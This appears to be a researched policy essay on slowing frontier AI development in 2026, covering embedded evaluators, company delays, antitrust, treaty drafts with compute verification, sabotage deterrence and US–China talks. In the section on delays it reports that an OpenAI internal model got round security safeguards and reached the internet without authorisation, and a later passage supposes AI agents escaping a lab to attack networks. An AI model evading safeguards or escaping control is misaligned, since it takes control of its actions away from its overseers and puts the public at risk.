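Embedded evaluators are supposed to let outsiders see whether a company is keeping its word. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

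The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the comparison with banks is misleading. He writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank examiners matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can only publish, and it is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Publication could still help if rivals respond to what they read. Hidden progress could undo pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so an evaluator who promptly reports new capabilities helps hold an agreement together. Redactions and delays undermine this, but a company's most informative evidence about its progress may also teach its rivals how to go faster. An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by publishing a verdict and keeping the evidence private, though rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

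A speed limit also has to be based on something measurable. Anthropic is experimenting with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. If Anthropic trained such a model every 90 days, its researchers would be without the newest one about 16 per cent of the time. They would still have the previous model, so the wait would slow them by less than that. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

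In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could still race until they reached that ceiling, whereas Amodei's rule applies from the start but sets no final limit. Companies would also have to agree on where to set the ceiling, and they would need a test of general intelligence that they couldn't easily game. In October, Altman had described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry, and The Information, in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, doubted that all the frontier developers would agree on one.

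### Antitrust and legislation

Companies that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. Courts have not been very sympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would make work unsafe. Courts have good reasons to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

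AI companies can probably agree on common safety tests without much legal risk. An agreement to train smaller models or release them later looks more like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Defense Production Act could provide some of that support, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements and give the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Congress could also limit model size or release dates itself, so that the companies would not need an agreement.

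A law would solve more of the problem than any other measure, because it can change the payoffs for every American company at once. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei's federal proposal would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Covering internal use matters because a company could otherwise keep its best model unreleased and use it to build the next one. Amodei would mostly let states pass stricter rules, and companies would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the federal law.

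In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a blunter measure, a moratorium on building new data centres for AI, to give democracy time to catch up. Inspectors can see a building site more easily than they can measure an algorithm, so the rule would be simple to enforce. But companies could still train models on the chips they already have, or build data centres abroad. The moratorium would also stop new data centres meant for harmless applications.

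Either law would be hard to pass. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### How much lead a slowdown costs

A U.S. law would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead, which he considers essential to the entente strategy. This limits how long the United States can slow down alone. If it works at half China's speed for 12 months, it loses six months of its lead. More generally, a country that works at a fraction *r* of its rival's speed for *T* months loses (1 − *r*) × *T* months. The table shows how long different leads would last if the rival kept a steady pace.

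| Lead at the start | At three-quarters of the rival's speed | At half the rival's speed | At a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| **6 months** | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| **24 months** | 96 months | 48 months | 24 months |

A gentler slowdown makes a country's lead last longer but doesn't give safety researchers any more extra time in total. If the United States developed AI at half speed for 12 months, researchers would have a year to prepare for six months of new capabilities. They would gain six months, and the country would lose six months of its lead over China. A complete stop would produce the same gain and loss in six months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which by this arithmetic would require a US lead of a year or two, unless China slowed down as well.

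In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined that America might be two years ahead and use six months of that lead to work on safety. The lead now looks much shorter. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the American research lead at only a few months. If the lead is three months, the US could develop AI at half speed for six months before losing it.

Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States can pace itself, because its more important advantage is in compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models). He estimates that it has about nine times as much as China. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it could recover lost ground quickly. Even if China pooled its chips and American companies did not, by his figures four American companies sharing the country's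 compute equally would each have more than twice as much as all of China. The argument is much weaker if export controls fail, or if Chinese companies can copy American advances without repeating the experiments.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei is asking for far too little. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal with China. If he is right about the number of years, American companies cannot solve the problem by coordinating only with each other.

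### Has anything slowed down?

Both leading companies have accepted some delay. OpenAI paused training in August, and Lotz says it delayed its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. Constantin says Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

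These delays fit the high-hazard case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader slows down for a while on its own, so Sacks was partly right that companies didn't need permission. But the model gives no reason to expect a long delay without a response from rivals, and Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains the day before Amodei announced his delay.

The companies kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, the same month reviewers were trying out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The companies may have trained these models before they decided to slow down, so the releases don't prove that pacing has failed.

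METR's estimate is more troubling. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. ABC News, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), contrasted the finding with Amodei's appeals for a slower pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

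METR's estimate describes Anthropic in October, before the delay to pretraining, so it cannot show whether the delay worked. By that estimate, halving Anthropic's current speed would only return the company to the pace of 2024 and 2025, which already worried many people. There is no sign so far that the frontier as a whole has slowed.

### The charge of self-interest

Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doesn't trust Amodei to stop it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.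 Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects a financial motive behind the whole campaign for a slowdown, since investors may not like companies spending billions on a race to build the biggest models.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November more than a thousand people had signed, including Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Amodei generally answers such criticism by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also maintains that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would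 stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

A leading company gains from a rule that freezes everyone in place, so Karpf's suspicion is reasonable when Amodei asks for common limits. It explains less well the delay to Anthropic's own training, which gives rivals a chance to catch up, or his refusal to ask for protection from lawsuits and state laws in return for federal regulation. The critics' charge of racing is harder to answer, because Anthropic can sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still go faster every month.

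## Agreements between the United States and China, and how they could be verified

The United States can slow down for much longer if China slows down too. Two governments that distrust each other can still reach an agreement, but it needs a limit clear enough that both know when either has crossed it, a way to detect a breach in time, and a response that would deter one.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often inspectors catch it. In the first payoff table, a penalty of more than 1 made restraint the better choice, but if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 2. Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. In the repeated game, restraint held if each side valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one, assuming that a rival responded to cheating after one round. If the rival takes four rounds to notice,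 and the cheat earns 4 in each of them, each side must value the next round at least 76 per cent as much as the present one. If the rival takes twelve rounds, the figure rises to 91 per cent. Leaders who fear that the next few months will decide everything are unlikely to value the future that highly.

### A draft treaty

People have been drafting such treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) applied principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to a proposed moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. It proposes to halt dangerous advances while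 leaving people free to use safe, current AI applications.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if they further train an existing model. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and accept monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the 10²⁴ limit.

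The draft agreement would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Inspectors could also demand access to suspected hidden sites. The agreement would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. If a state persisted in activities the agreement bans, members could impose sanctions and ultimately use sabotage or force, even if that state had never signed.

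The table below shows why Scher and colleagues set the treaty's limit at only 16 chips. Each H100 is assumed to do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, and to draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 22 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
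| **1,000** | 1.4 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| **100,000** | 140 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Training an AI model on 16 hidden chips would take five years to reach the banned amount of compute, which gives inspectors plenty of time, but a thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse and could reach it in a month.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Enforcement is the hardest part to imagine. Sanctions and force might stop a small country, but no coalition could bomb American or Chinese data centres without risking a nuclear war. If either country cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again.

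### How inspectors would check

Chips are easier to count than programs because very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could enter each chip's serial number in a register at the factory and track the chip to a data centre. They would miss chips sold or smuggled before the register began. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and the register missed 1 per cent of them, 100,000 would be unaccounted for (the bottom row of the table).

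China's growing production of its own chips makes an agreement harder to verify. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it built its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China's industry is many years behind. But the more chips China makes for itself, the less of its supply an American register of exports will cover, and the more an agreement will depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

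Satellites can spot large data centres by their construction, cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors can then go inside to compare the chips with the register, measure the power supply and look for the fast connections that large training runs need. But a hall full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and developers would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A developer could leave a run out of its records, so inspectors would also have to check that the declared work accounted for all of the chips' time. Companies would worry about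 exposing their methods, and governments about exposing military work.

Engineers could build some of the checks into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. Other designs would make a chip stop working unless someone renewed its licence, or limit how many chips could work together. These mechanisms could detect smuggling and large unauthorised clusters, but they wouldn't cover older chips, and a government with a chip in its own laboratory would have a good chance of breaking them. Both sides would also have to trust the mechanisms. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

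Intelligence agencies would detect some of what the inspectors miss. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and notice when well-known researchers stop publishing. A whistleblower may be the only way to learn about a secret advance in algorithms. But intelligence is often ambiguous, and a government that reveals its best evidence may lose the source, so it can know about a breach without being able to prove it. The methods work better together, since a country that cheated would have to keep its chips off the register, hide its power use from satellites and keep every employee quiet.

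### When less compute is enough

A limit on compute restricts capability only indirectly, and better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the original GPT-4 within the 10²⁴ limit in about three years. If automated research shortened the halving time to three months, matching it would take 13 months.

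Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but then smaller hidden clusters would matter, and those are harder to find. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. Verifying that restriction would be much harder than counting chips, because a promising idea can be written in a notebook and many algorithms have harmless uses.

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 allows current AI to stay in use. This has since become a bigger loophole, because existing models now do some of the research that makes AI more efficient. An agreement signed today would therefore have to limit what existing models may work on, as well as the training of new ones. Governments could enforce it more easily if they signed it soon, while dangerous training still needs tens of thousands of chips.

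### Missiles and microbes

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors visit its bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for years and checked what left its gates. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was much like a banned missile's, so the inspectors had to tell the two apart. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would similarly have to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones.

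The INF Treaty suggests that enemies can accept very intrusive inspections, but missiles were easier to verify than AI would be. A missile takes up space and has one purpose, whereas a model can be copied in seconds and the chips that train it can also run hospital software. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have given either a decisive advantage. A small breach of an AI agreement would matter much more if a few months' lead is decisive. Even with its inspections, the INF Treaty failed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile.

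The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. It forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and a country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

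An AI treaty without inspections would invite the same kind of cheating, and perhaps more of it, because governments see more military use in AI than most of them saw in biological weapons in 1972. AI is easier to police in one respect, since frontier training still needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity, whereas a germ laboratory can be hidden in a vaccine factory. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, because the same capabilities can then be trained in smaller facilities, which are easier to hide.

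### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that fear of sabotage could restrain the two countries without a treaty. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The rivals could begin by spying and quietly corrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this has little reason to try.

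MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a country after it attacks, while MAIM relies on stopping a rival's AI project in time. In the first payoff table, suppose successful sabotage reduces a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 1. Racing alone then has a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint if sabotage works more than a third of the time. That success rate is fairly low, so the threat could deter a racer that believes its rival will carry it out.

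Critics doubt that a rival would notice a breakthrough in automated research in time, because from outside it might look like a data centre's normal operation. There is also no agreed line between normal progress and a bid for dominance, so a nervous government might attack too early. Sabotage may only delay the target, since copies of a model can survive elsewhere and the target can move its computers underground or spread them across more sites. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could also start a war, which deterrence is supposed to prevent.

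Hendrycks and his co-authors respond to some of these problems. Large AI projects employ many people and have poor security, so spies can learn a lot without seeing everything. Nuclear deterrence has also worked without exact red lines. Because the possible responses range from small to very large, a government with uncertain evidence can start with a small one. They also recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities.

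These answers are fairly convincing for a huge project that takes a year. They are weaker for a sudden jump in algorithms, which is also the hardest case for verifying a treaty. MAIM requires much of what a treaty requires, including a limit that both sides understand and good information about the other side. Without an agreement, each government would have to guess what limit its rival has set.

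### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to verify compliance, but it didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted to do.

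Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026, when they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States shortly before the summit (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they set no limits on AI development.

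The American and Chinese announcements differed slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but that the Chinese text still calls it AI. This difference in terms is harmless here but would matter in a treaty that limited superintelligence.

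Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, the Chinese government might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, which would benefit both countries even if they kept racing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before such a crisis happens.

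Four days after the summit ended, Trump signed the accord with six AI companies and said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American firms (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

News reports disagree about how far the dialogue had progressed by November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries were still setting it up (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it, and hoped the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests would help prepare for a treaty, because a limit on capability needs a measurement that both sides accept.

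Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Afterwards they and their officials described the results in different ways:

- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not defined "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying the same day that he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology.
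- Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI, as AsiaOne reported.

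Bessent's version is the most specific and would extend the Lima agreement beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms. Nobody has said what counts as a "major" action, and an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the agreement would have no inspections to verify compliance.

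Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the exchange they had promised for November. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Can they agree without trust?

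Gewirtz and Sheehan judged in September that neither country was ready to slow down, and they expect talks to reduce specific dangers while the race continues. The diplomacy so far supports that expectation. Both governments have accepted measures that would help even if the other side cheated, such as a warning channel, but neither has offered to give up any capability.

Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments distrust each other and design inspections to work despite that. The INF Treaty supports this approach, since Reagan and Gorbachev did not need to trust each other to let inspectors in. It also suggests governments can change their minds quickly. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, and their government signed the treaty four years later. But inspections can only reassure governments that already want a limit, and Trump and Xi have not said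 they want one.

Engineers could test the inspections before leaders decide on an agreement. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of verifying a limit on the size of tests. The two countries had signed the treaty setting that limit in 1974, but it took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it. A similar experiment with AI could start with one data centre in each country and a few hundred chips, and neither government would have to slow its AI development.
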